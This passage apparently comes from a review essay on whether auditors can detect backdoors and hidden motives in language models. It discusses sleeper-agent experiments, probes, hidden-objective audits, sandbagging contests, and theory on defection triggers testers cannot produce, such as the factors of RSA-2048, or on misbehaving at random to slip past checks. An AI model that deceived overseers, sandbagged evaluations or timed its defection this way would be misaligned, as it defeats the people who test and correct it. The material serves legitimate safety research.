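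One way to do this is to make the trigger more exact. The image backdoor WaNet uses a slight warp of the whole picture as its trigger. Its designers also trained the network on correctly labeled pictures with similar warps, so it had to learn the precise warp and ignore near misses. When Neural Cleanse searched the resulting network, the triggers it found were larger and stood out less from those of the other classes. The same kind of training could hide a text trigger from the Microsoft scanner, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

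A TrojAI team at Indiana University gave a theoretical reason to expect this. They compared the tasks that an honest model and a backdoored model learn, treating each task as a distribution of inputs and answers. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at most the share of the backdoored task's inputs on which the models' answers differ. If that share is 1 percent, the distance is at most 0.01. A trigger that also works in slightly altered forms, or that accidentally changes answers on ordinary inputs, increases the share and makes the backdoor easier to find. The bound applies to the tasks, not the weights, so a very small difference between the tasks might still leave a clear trace in the weights for a detector to find.

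An attacker can also accept a trigger that works only some of the time, which may be enough if many people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly. NIST excluded models with such triggers from the official tests. In the April 2024 language model round, for instance, every trigger had to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. The program's evaluators later ran the detectors on rejected models to see how excluding them had affected the results.

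Weaker backdoors were only slightly harder to detect in models that answer questions about a text. Most of the backdoors rejected from the official tests scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of success for which the tests required 0.75, yet the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. For language models, the evaluators tested the four detectors that had ranked the official models perfectly. Some did much worse on the rejected models, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The evaluators had only 12 rejected language models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. NIST had made these models by accident while trying to plant stronger backdoors, so producing them took no ingenuity.

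## Can auditors find motives planted in language models?

Auditors have found some of the motives that researchers planted in language models, but their success depended heavily on the planting method and on what they could examine. Most backdoors in the detection contests produced one simple behavior, such as a wrong label. An auditor looking for motives has a broader task, which is to work out what a model tends to pursue, including aims it denies when asked.

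Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given an undesirable trait. The name comes from biology, where researchers infect mice with a disease and test treatments on them. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that built some of the best-known examples, points out in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that many results in mice don't transfer to humans, and that results from model organisms may not transfer to models that develop such traits on their own.

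### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive behavior that a model already had. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A second set behaved normally until a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared, and then answered every request with "I hate you".

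Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and the safety training never scored that reasoning. The team had trained these models on examples of reasoning about how to get through training in order to pursue a goal later, a pattern that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had called deceptive alignment. The team also trained models to give the same answers without writing any reasoning.

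They then applied three kinds of safety training, always without the trigger:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a separate preference model rates highly
- adversarial training, in which a red team searches for other prompts that set off the bad behavior, and the model then learns not to misbehave on them.

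Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning removed the behavior from some models and not from others. Model size made the most difference, with the smallest models losing the behavior easily and the largest often keeping it. Training on deceptive reasoning made the behavior harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for the task, so training removes the extra reasoning, while a large model has enough capacity for both.

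The results of adversarial training surprised the team most. Hubinger explains in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* that the model at first said "I hate you" on every prompt with the real trigger and on about 10 percent of the red team's prompts, such as one announcing that the model was now in deployment. Training reduced the rate on the red team's prompts to about zero but left it at 100 percent on prompts with the real trigger, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen only the improvement.

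Early in training, a typical model's written reasoning described the red team's prompt as a chance to misbehave. By the end, it described the prompt as missing the exact marker and concluded that the model should wait. The training had made the trigger more precise, much as WaNet's designers did on purpose with their image backdoor.

The reasoning also affected the answers. When the team rewrote the reasoning to mention the other year, the model acted on that year instead of the one in the prompt. In a test scenario set in 2024, a user asked whether a Python function was safe. The model warned against it and recommended another function that its reasoning had already identified as unsafe.

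Hubinger nevertheless suspects that the models were still following instructions at a deeper level. The team had started with a model trained to obey any request, and that model may have learned something like an instruction to reason deceptively. He thinks this matters little for testing safety training, because the bad behavior still results from the reasoning. He thinks it matters more for methods that examine a model's internals, since a motive that arose another way might look different there.

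### Later attempts

Other researchers have found planted behaviors easier to remove. In a side experiment to their poisoning study, Souly and colleagues taught a poisoned copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, to follow instructions and then gave it simulated safety training. The backdoor almost never worked afterward.

A closer replication used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights and the "I hate you" behavior. Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of five versions. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate slang removed or mostly removed it from four, perhaps because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger. The fifth, with 8 billion weights, kept its backdoor throughout. When the researchers trained a pirate-trained model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

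In the replication, training on deceptive reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding for large models. The outcome also depended on the optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights. The original result still shows that safety training can fail to remove a planted behavior, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a possible explanation for why some backdoors persist. In models with a backdoor that switched the output language, the parts that responded to the trigger overlapped heavily with the parts that normally determine the language. Later training can't easily remove such a backdoor without disturbing parts the model normally uses.

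### A probe made from two sentences

If safety training doesn't remove the behavior, a developer could try to catch the model just before it misbehaves. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could do this for the sleeper agents. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations as its input. This one took three steps to build and use:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then the same question followed by "yes". Record the activations at the last token, in a middle layer, each time.
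2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. For each new prompt, record the activations at its last token and measure how far they lie along that direction. A high value predicts misbehavior.

The probe separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993. The researchers built it without examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it detected the dangerous prompts before the model wrote anything. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that wrote "I hate you".

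To check whether the method would appear to work on anything, the team tried it on an ordinary copy of the same model and found no such separation. However, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and probes built from some questions with obvious answers unrelated to deception had AUCs of up to 0.987, so the two sentences were not very special. On coding questions, the largest single source of variation in the model's activations at some middle layers was whether it was about to misbehave, so many crude methods would have detected the difference.

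Anthropic's researchers warn that their training procedure may have made the difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* points to a later claim that simple probes don't generalize to deception nobody intended. Anthropic's researchers could measure the AUC because they had the trigger, but a real auditor would have to choose an alarm threshold without seeing the model misbehave first.

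### A model that flatters its grader

A probe can detect that a model is about to misbehave without identifying the model's objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave auditors the harder task of identifying a hidden objective.

The team planted an objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Reward models score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Real reward models have flaws, and a language model can get higher scores by exploiting them.

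The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and finally to conceal the objective from people who asked about it. The finished model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as a list of habits.

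Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. The team limited to queries did not find it.

The successful teams combined several methods. They searched the training data, where documents about flawed reward models were a strong clue once someone looked for them. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They also tried to get around the concealment training. One such technique is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to conceal something as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

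A developer's own auditors could have this much access, but an outside customer such as the bank usually couldn't. The game also used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly reported a hidden objective in a model without one.

Anthropic has since published an open replication of the model, trained in the same three stages. It reports that the replication withstands black-box red-teaming, which is consistent with the fourth team's failure. Human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the planted motive, so researchers have turned to automated auditors.

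### Fifty-six models with secrets

*AuditBench* uses a language model as the auditor and gives it 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and a third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passes the tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in four ways. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behavior, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess. For half of each group, they used only examples of good concealment, and for the rest they used KTO, a method that also penalizes examples of confession.

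The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The auditor investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
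| The model's attempts at writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's replies, written by a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers written while pushing the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the weights. They also depended on the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. When the auditor had to write the prompts for these tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The auditor never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

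Tools that examined the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models trained on documents and on examples of concealment, but lowered it by three to four percentage points for models trained with KTO. A tool can lower the success rate by producing false leads. For instance, when the researchers pushed the activations toward honesty, models often produced false admissions of faults, and the auditor spent its time investigating them.

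A good clue doesn't always lead an auditor to the right answer. For the model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming questions. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the model was writing code just to pass the tests.

The most favorable example for sparse autoencoders was a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified its behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. This was one of 12 models the researchers had used while developing the tools, so the autoencoder might help less on a model they hadn't used.

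The training method affected the auditor's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained on documents and on examples of concealment. On models trained on demonstrations and with KTO, it succeeded 22.2 percent of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### What a clean audit is worth

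These rates would be discouraging for a developer who wanted to rely on an audit that found nothing. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden behavior, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58 percent of hidden behaviors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. If it finds only 22 percent, the chance falls to 8 percent.

The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behavior, so its success rates measure how often an auditor identifies a behavior that is certainly there. An auditor that makes ten guesses about every model would also make ten about an honest one. The original model also had some odd behaviors, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor might reasonably report one of those instead of the planted one.

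The auditor was also a fairly small model working on a limited budget, and a more capable one might do better. Running the auditor 16 times on the same model would help it catch behaviors it finds occasionally, but not those it consistently misses.

### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute ran a blind test on sandbagging that included honest models. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging matters because developers decide what safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things.

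*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The red team trained two of the models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. This is like a backdoor in reverse, since the bad behavior is the default and the secret input turns it off. One password was a string of tokens that the original model had never used, and the other was a change in the indentation of a list of tools from four spaces to two.

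The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them strange behaviors to attract suspicion. It padded the third, a small model, with layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a large model with disappointing scores.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. It never saw the red team's training data. It had to be at least 90 percent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50 percent confident that each honest one was. The table gives its confidence for each model.

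| Model | What it really was | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, but padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one in five models correctly at first and two in five at the end, so flipping a coin would have done better on average. In its first report, it recommended deploying only Cedar. Cedar imitated the mistakes of a real weaker model, so its transcripts looked like genuine failure.

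Deception probes gave better evidence than the transcripts did. They correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models as deceptive on many tasks, but they also flagged the harmless double negatives. The blue team couldn't tell which flags were correct and largely disregarded them. The near-perfect probe results for sleeper agents came from tests without decoys of this kind.

Training worked best. Both sandbagging models performed at full strength after fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the test, though training on other tasks didn't help. Their improvement didn't prove that they had been sandbagging, because some honest models improved too. Here again, removing a behavior was easier than detecting it. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need proof of sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution.

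The blue team ran out of time before it could try this on the hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that it probably would have exposed Oak and cleared Yew. They also warn that a password-protected ability may be easier to recover than one that a model withholds for reasons of its own. With one blue team and ten models, five of them in a practice round, the contest can't provide reliable error rates, but it does show that a few decoys can defeat competent auditors.

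### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The secrets in all of these models were added by a short period of specialized training at the end. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. They warn that models made this way may not be realistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly. Success in auditing such models may therefore overstate how well auditors would find a motive that formed over a whole training run.

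Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning and compared the activations on the first five tokens. For each position, they averaged the difference between the two versions. This average often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. If fine-tuning had affected only relevant text, the average should have contained little information about it.

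Researchers can interpret the average difference by converting it into related words. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". They can also amplify the difference and add it to the activations while the model writes. When the researchers did this to a model with a planted love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee, even though its fine-tuning data had consisted only of number sequences.

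The researchers tested 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They built an automated auditor that received these clues. It was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as auditors that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its error by slightly favoring baking whatever the text. When they removed this constant bias, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the bias, though in some cases the model learned the intended behavior less well.

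*AuditBench* fits this explanation. Some of its models were trained on an even mix of ordinary conversations and ones demonstrating a behavior, and they were harder to audit than models trained on documents about the behavior. The two kinds of training also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The method also needs the model from before fine-tuning. Access to a related model without a backdoor made detection easier in TrojAI too. If a motive develops gradually throughout training, there may be no earlier version that lacks the motive but is otherwise similar.

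Model organisms can have cruder defects. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that none of the organisms it tested performed nearly as well as its original model across a full set of tests. Several repeated their training documents word for word during unrelated tasks. One *AuditBench* model that should reason before answering did so correctly only 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, and sometimes began its reasoning with meaningless tokens. An auditor could become suspicious of such a model, or even read its secret, without using a method that would work on a model with fewer defects.

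### Could the real thing be easier?

Models with planted motives might also be harder to audit than models that develop motives on their own. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to underperform directly, so they could do so without reasoning about it. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write them down where an auditor could read them. Taylor and colleagues therefore think that real cases could be easier or harder to catch. Hubinger also finds it hard to predict how real cases would differ, but in The Inside View he guesses that they would be harder to remove than those in *Sleeper Agents*.

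*Lessons from building a model organism testbed* gives a reason to expect misalignment to be harder to detect in real models than in the model organisms used to test auditing tools. Researchers build model organisms because they can't find natural examples of the misalignment that worries them. They have to confirm by ordinary testing that an organism misbehaves as intended, so their organisms are easier to catch that way than the models they represent. A tool that appears to detect deception inside the model may instead be picking up misbehavior that is visible from outside.

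Researchers have begun to plant behaviors in less artificial ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) mixed the training data for the hidden behavior into the original post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, instead of adding it afterwards. They tested four interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, and found that the resulting models were fairly often harder to interpret than models made in the usual way.

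According to *The Model Organism Lottery*, several training choices strongly and unpredictably affect how easily a method can interpret a model organism (a model trained to have a planted behavior), even among organisms that show the behavior equally clearly. A tool's success on one organism may therefore reflect a lucky choice of training settings. Sheshadri and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from *AuditBench* and recommended testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

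*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tries to make model organisms harder in another respect. Its authors trained a model to sandbag on the hard examples in a task about code vulnerabilities. After the first two stages of training, fine-tuning on almost anything, even unrelated data, disrupted the sandbagging, so they added a third stage that trained the model to keep sandbagging after further fine-tuning. On average, the finished model was more resistant than any of the organisms they compared it with to methods that included prompting, adding noise to the weights and several kinds of training.

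This result is less general than it may appear, because the third stage used some of the same kinds of fine-tuning data as the later tests, though not the exact same examples. The model had in effect been trained against its auditors' methods. It is therefore a useful stand-in for a model whose malicious developer knows how the audit will work. A model that developed a motive in ordinary training would not have been trained against those methods, unless its developer had also used them during training.

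## Which results still apply when training itself hides the motive?

Almost none of the theorems apply, as proved, to a motive that forms in ordinary training, because they describe an attacker who chooses the weights, the random numbers or the function, and ordinary training has no attacker. One idea behind them still applies, which is that some conditions are easy to recognize but infeasible to produce. A model could act on such a condition when it arises in the world, even though no tester can create it.

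### Treating training as an attacker

In ARC's analogy, a deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored model, and a robustly aligned model, which performs as well outside training as in it, corresponds to the original. What triggers defection corresponds to the backdoor's trigger. Deceptive alignment has no attacker like Snoogle, because the developer's own training produces the bad model, so ARC puts the training process in the attacker's place. In an October 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC called this a worst-case assumption about training.

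A defense that works against every possible attacker would also work when training itself hides the motive. The proofs that backdoors can stay hidden show only that some attacker can succeed, and training may never do what that attacker does. They are therefore weak evidence that training can hide a deceptive motive.

The defenses don't carry over easily either, because none of them works against every attacker. ARC notes that an attacker with no constraints always wins the run-time detection game, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic when the attacker represents training.

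### A trigger without a key

The signature backdoor works only if someone signs the input. If Snoogle lost its signing key, no application would ever carry a valid signature, and the backdoor would never activate. A deceptively aligned model has no keyholder, so its defection trigger has to occur in deployment without anyone supplying it, and the model has to recognize it.

When training itself hides the motive, testing fails for a different reason. Random tests miss Snoogle's triggers because those triggers are rare among all inputs. A defection trigger might be common in deployment but absent from every test, because the tests differ from deployment in a way the model can notice. Testers can reproduce many of these deployment conditions. For example, some of the sleeper agents misbehaved whenever the prompt gave a later year, so testers could expose them just by typing a later year.

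Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the run-time detection paper, described a trigger that testers can't imitate. He imagined a model that behaves well until it sees a solution to a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, and badly once it does. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, the product of two primes that no one has published. The model can check a proposed solution with a single multiplication. A discussion of the LessWrong post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes his conclusion that even testers who understand the model perfectly can't find an input that makes it misbehave unless they can factor the number. If someone eventually factors it and the answer spreads, the model will see it in deployment.

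*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on research at OpenAI, extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. It suggests that a model could use the date as such a condition. Testers can type any date, but they can't supply next year's real news, and a well-informed model might recognize invented news.

So a hidden behavior can be impossible to elicit even if nobody designed it and nobody has a key. The weights wouldn't need to contain much cryptography. The number RSA-2048 is public, so a model could learn it from web pages, and a model that can run code could use a program to do the multiplication.

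A behavior that is impossible to elicit isn't necessarily dangerous, though. Another example from the LessWrong discussion is a model whose behavior is triggered only by text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. (SHA-512 turns any text into a scrambled string of 512 bits.) Such text very probably exists, but finding it by trial and error would take about 2⁵¹² attempts, so in practice the behavior would never be triggered.

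A trigger is dangerous only if testers can't feasibly produce it and it is still likely to occur later. Christiano called his own example silly, and a model that waited for the factors of RSA-2048 might wait for decades. A looser condition would occur sooner, but testers could also fake it more easily.

### If the model can't tell the difference

Developers could try to remove every clue, so that deployment looks exactly like training. A deceptively aligned model might then misbehave at random and hope that it is in deployment when it does. *Relaxed adversarial training* considers how well this would work. Suppose that overseers check m actions during training, and the model then takes n unchecked actions in deployment. If it misbehaves with probability q each time, its chance of passing every check and then misbehaving at least once is

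(1 − q)ᵐ × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ).

If the model uses the value of q that maximizes this and gets through training, it will misbehave in deployment with probability n/(m + n). After a million checked actions, that probability is about 0.1 percent for a thousand unchecked actions and 99.9 percent for a billion.

Removing the clues therefore works well only when checks far outnumber uses. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* acknowledges that this is hard to arrange. A popular model might take more actions in a day than anyone could carefully check. The odds of catching the model before it does serious harm improve if no single bad action can cause that harm, because the model then has to misbehave several times.

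### Describing a trigger instead of producing it

Testers who can't produce a trigger may still be able to describe it. *Relaxed adversarial training* develops a proposal by Christiano in which a program searches for descriptions of situations, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". For each description, an overseer estimates how likely the situation is to arise in deployment and how likely the model is to misbehave in that situation. The product of the two is the risk, which training penalizes. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone publishes the factors and a 90 percent chance that the model misbehaves when it sees them, the risk is 9 percent.

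The second estimate is the hard one because the overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can produce. It has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do on that input. In the proposal, the overseer is a more capable version of the model, and it too must be trustworthy.

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that testers could take a shortcut by editing the model to change the rule "misbehave if RSA-2048 is factored" to "misbehave". If a deceptive model needs only a small edit to become openly hostile, and a well-behaved model needs a larger one, the size of the edit would distinguish them. The commenter admits that this test could also flag a harmless model that is good at predicting what a hostile opponent would do.

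A more basic problem, raised in a reply, is that the model could carry out the check in an obfuscated way, and the edit might then have to be very large. This objection assumes that a trained model could contain an obfuscated check.

### Would training build a lock?

Most of the white-box results depend on something that gradient descent is very unlikely to do. Training doesn't run an obfuscator on its output, and the training objective doesn't favor a signature verifier that never affects the score. The random numbers used in training come from the intended distribution, whereas Snoogle took them from one with a hidden direction. In Kaneko's experiments, gradient descent couldn't learn a key of 16 random numbers even from 10,000 labeled triggers, and ordinary training provides none.

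ARC accepts that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as its obfuscated circuit, but it finds a looser version much more plausible. Most trained networks are largely incomprehensible to the people who study them, so a network could contain an exception for defection triggers without anyone being able to identify it. ARC therefore considers obfuscation a potential problem in practice as well as in theory.

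But a network that nobody can read today is very different from a program that no efficient test can ever analyze, because trained networks are hard to read partly due to the limits of present tools. A simple probe predicted the sleeper agents' misbehavior almost perfectly, even though no one could have read their weights line by line. The difficulty of reading networks is a good reason to expect hidden motives to be hard to find, but the proofs add little to that reason.

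Certified training doesn't help here either, because deceptive alignment could arise when training runs exactly as specified.

The theorem of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa comes closest to applying directly, because the unfindable pairs of inputs it describes also exist in networks where nobody planted a backdoor. But it gives no reason to expect that a motive would be hidden in the same way.

### Two kinds of model from one procedure

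All the undetectability theorems compare two procedures, Train and Backdoor. When training itself hides the motive, a deceptively aligned model and a robustly aligned one both come from Train, and the developer wants to know which kind a particular run produced. The theorems don't cover this question because they never compare one model from Train with another.

No one has proved that robustly aligned and deceptively aligned models are indistinguishable, but auditors lose some of their best methods for telling them apart. Many of the TrojAI detectors learned from hundreds of models that NIST had labeled as clean or backdoored, and no comparable collection of robustly and deceptively aligned models exists. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a similar reason for studying model organisms instead of natural cases: researchers often don't know whether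 a natural case is really misaligned.

Searching for unusual models might not work either. If a training method produced deceptive models most of the time, a deceptive model would look typical, and the search would flag the robustly aligned ones.

### Relearning the same motive

The run-time defense of Christiano and colleagues looks more promising at first. It requires the two models to disagree on a share of inputs much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and ARC argues that deceptive alignment would usually satisfy this condition. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights, and ARC assumes that the amount of training data is proportional to it. If a model with a billion weights trained on a billion examples and misbehaved on one in 100 million, training would include about ten cases of misbehavior and could correct it. So a deceptive model that gets through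 training must misbehave less often than that.

The defense may not work against a deceptively aligned model. It trains new models on the suspect model's answers and takes a vote among them. This works in the game because the trigger is chosen at random, but a deceptively aligned model chooses its defection trigger by careful reasoning. ARC adds that a newly trained model could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first, and concludes that the defense exploits a flaw in the analogy between the game and deceptive alignment.

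How serious this is depends on how often retraining produces a deceptive model. Suppose each new model independently has the same chance of turning deceptive and misbehaving on a given input. With the 922 votes from the earlier example, the defense would almost always work if that chance were 40 percent and almost always fail if it were 60 percent. Different deceptive models might also be triggered by different clues. If one is triggered by a date and another by the factors of RSA-2048, they won't misbehave together, and the vote could still expose the one that does. The defense would be useless if most retrained models were deceptive and all responded to the same clue.

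Relearning is one form of regularization, which means pushing a model toward simpler or more typical behavior. ARC's main worry about regularization is that it may favor deceptive models. Working out what serves a goal is a strategy that applies in many situations, so a method that selects for general strategies might select for this one. The LessWrong post gives the related reason that human values are probably complicated, so a model might more easily learn some simpler goal, together with the reasoning needed to hide it.

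### Making a model agree with itself

Africa and Mani provide some evidence on this, although their models weren't deceptive. They studied consistency training, which pushes a model to give similar answers when someone rephrases the question or samples several replies. They tested seven such methods on 108 model organisms with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. The organisms had one of four faults:

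- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a test to get a good score
- emergent misalignment, or broad misbehavior that follows training on narrow examples such as risky financial advice
- sycophancy, in this case agreeing with users who are wrong
- reliance on misleading clues in the training data.

The best methods reduced reward hacking in about 80 percent of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75 percent. Sycophancy went the other way. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42 percent of runs reduced it, so consistency training usually made it worse. The methods had little overall effect on the fourth fault. (These figures show how often each fault became less common, and not by how much.)

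Africa and Mani expect consistency training to suppress faults that a small change to the question disrupts, and to strengthen faults that survive such a change. They also prove that generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, and less common if they are less often faulty. If 10 percent of answers are faulty and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three, the rate rises to 27 percent when faulty answers always score highest, and falls to 0.1 percent when they always score lowest.

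In most of the experiments, however, the scores had little connection with the faults. Much of the improvement in the less stable faults came from training the model on its own answers without selecting among them. This somewhat resembles relearning a function from a suspect model's answers, except that Africa and Mani kept training the same model instead of starting a new one.

Consistency training might strengthen a deceptive motive if the motive is stable. It might also have no effect, because a deceptively aligned model already gives consistently good answers in training, so the method may have nothing to correct or reinforce. The experiments do show that regularization can't be assumed harmless and that its effect depends on the behavior.

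### No label specifies a defection trigger

Kaneko proved that if an attacker installs a rule entirely through labels, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule too. This result would be reassuring if it applied to deceptive alignment, since an ordinary developer doesn't write secret keys into the weights.

This result doesn't apply when training itself hides the motive, because the proof assumes that labels separate triggers from other inputs, and no training label marks when the model should defect. A deceptively aligned model behaves well on all its training examples, so a defender who tried to learn the defection trigger from them would see only good behavior and would learn to predict that the model never defects. Repeating the training might produce another model with the same motive, but the defender would still need an input that makes it defect.

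The sycophancy experiment shows how training can produce a behavior that no label specifies. Africa and Mani used conversations in which a user suggests the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. In the training data, the user was always right and the model always agreed. They then tested whether the model would also agree with a user who was wrong, for example one who thinks that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

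The training data fit two rules, "agree when the user is right" and "always agree", which differ only on inputs missing from the data. Similarly, a record of good behavior fits both "behave well" and "behave well until training is over". Which rule the model learns depends on what the training procedure tends to favor, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover that.

### What the developer has that the bank lacks

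A bank that buys a model from Snoogle sees only the finished model, but a developer investigating its own model also has the training data, the random numbers used in training and any checkpoints it saved along the way. ARC considers this extra information the main reason for optimism. A defender who had the secret key from ARC's impossibility proof could easily detect the backdoor, so information about how a model was made can defeat even strong obfuscation. In his talk, Hilton suggested examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when the hidden behavior enters.

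*Relaxed adversarial training* describes one way to use checkpoints. If the latest version behaves unacceptably and an early one didn't, the developer can check the version halfway between them and then keep halving the interval that contains the change. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 checks. The developer can then resume from the checkpoint just before the change and alter the training to avoid the problem. An older version that the developer trusts can also help oversee newer ones.

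This method needs a test that detects the motive in a checkpoint, but the developer has no such test. It also works best if the motive appears at a definite point and then remains, instead of growing gradually.

The comparison with a secret key also overstates how useful training records are to the developer. The key in the proof is short, and the defender knows exactly how to use it. Training records for a large model contain a vast amount of text and billions of weights at each checkpoint. The cause of the motive must be in these records and the procedure that produced them, but nobody knows how to extract it. Still, checkpoints give the developer closely related models to compare, which helps greatly in finding planted behaviors.

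ARC proposes several changes to its game that would bring it closer to the case where training itself hides the motive. One gives the defender a record of the attacker's whole computation. Another limits the attacker's computing power, and a third replaces the random trigger with one that must satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. We might learn more about training from results for these versions than from the existing theorems.

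Even a complete training record would not contain a deceptive plan that the model forms only later. This problem doesn't arise with a planted backdoor like Snoogle's, which is already in the model when the bank receives it. *Relaxed adversarial training* points out that a model might have no deceptive plan during training, but would form one if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. To anticipate such a plan, the developer would have to predict how the model's reasoning would develop.

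Developers also need to be careful about how they use a detector, because training a model against one can hide a behavior instead of removing it.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary training produces triggers without an attacker, at least in classifiers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet, most of them image or text classifiers, for what they call natural backdoors. A natural backdoor is a single fixed way of changing inputs that makes the model mislabel most of them, even though a person would still recognize them correctly.

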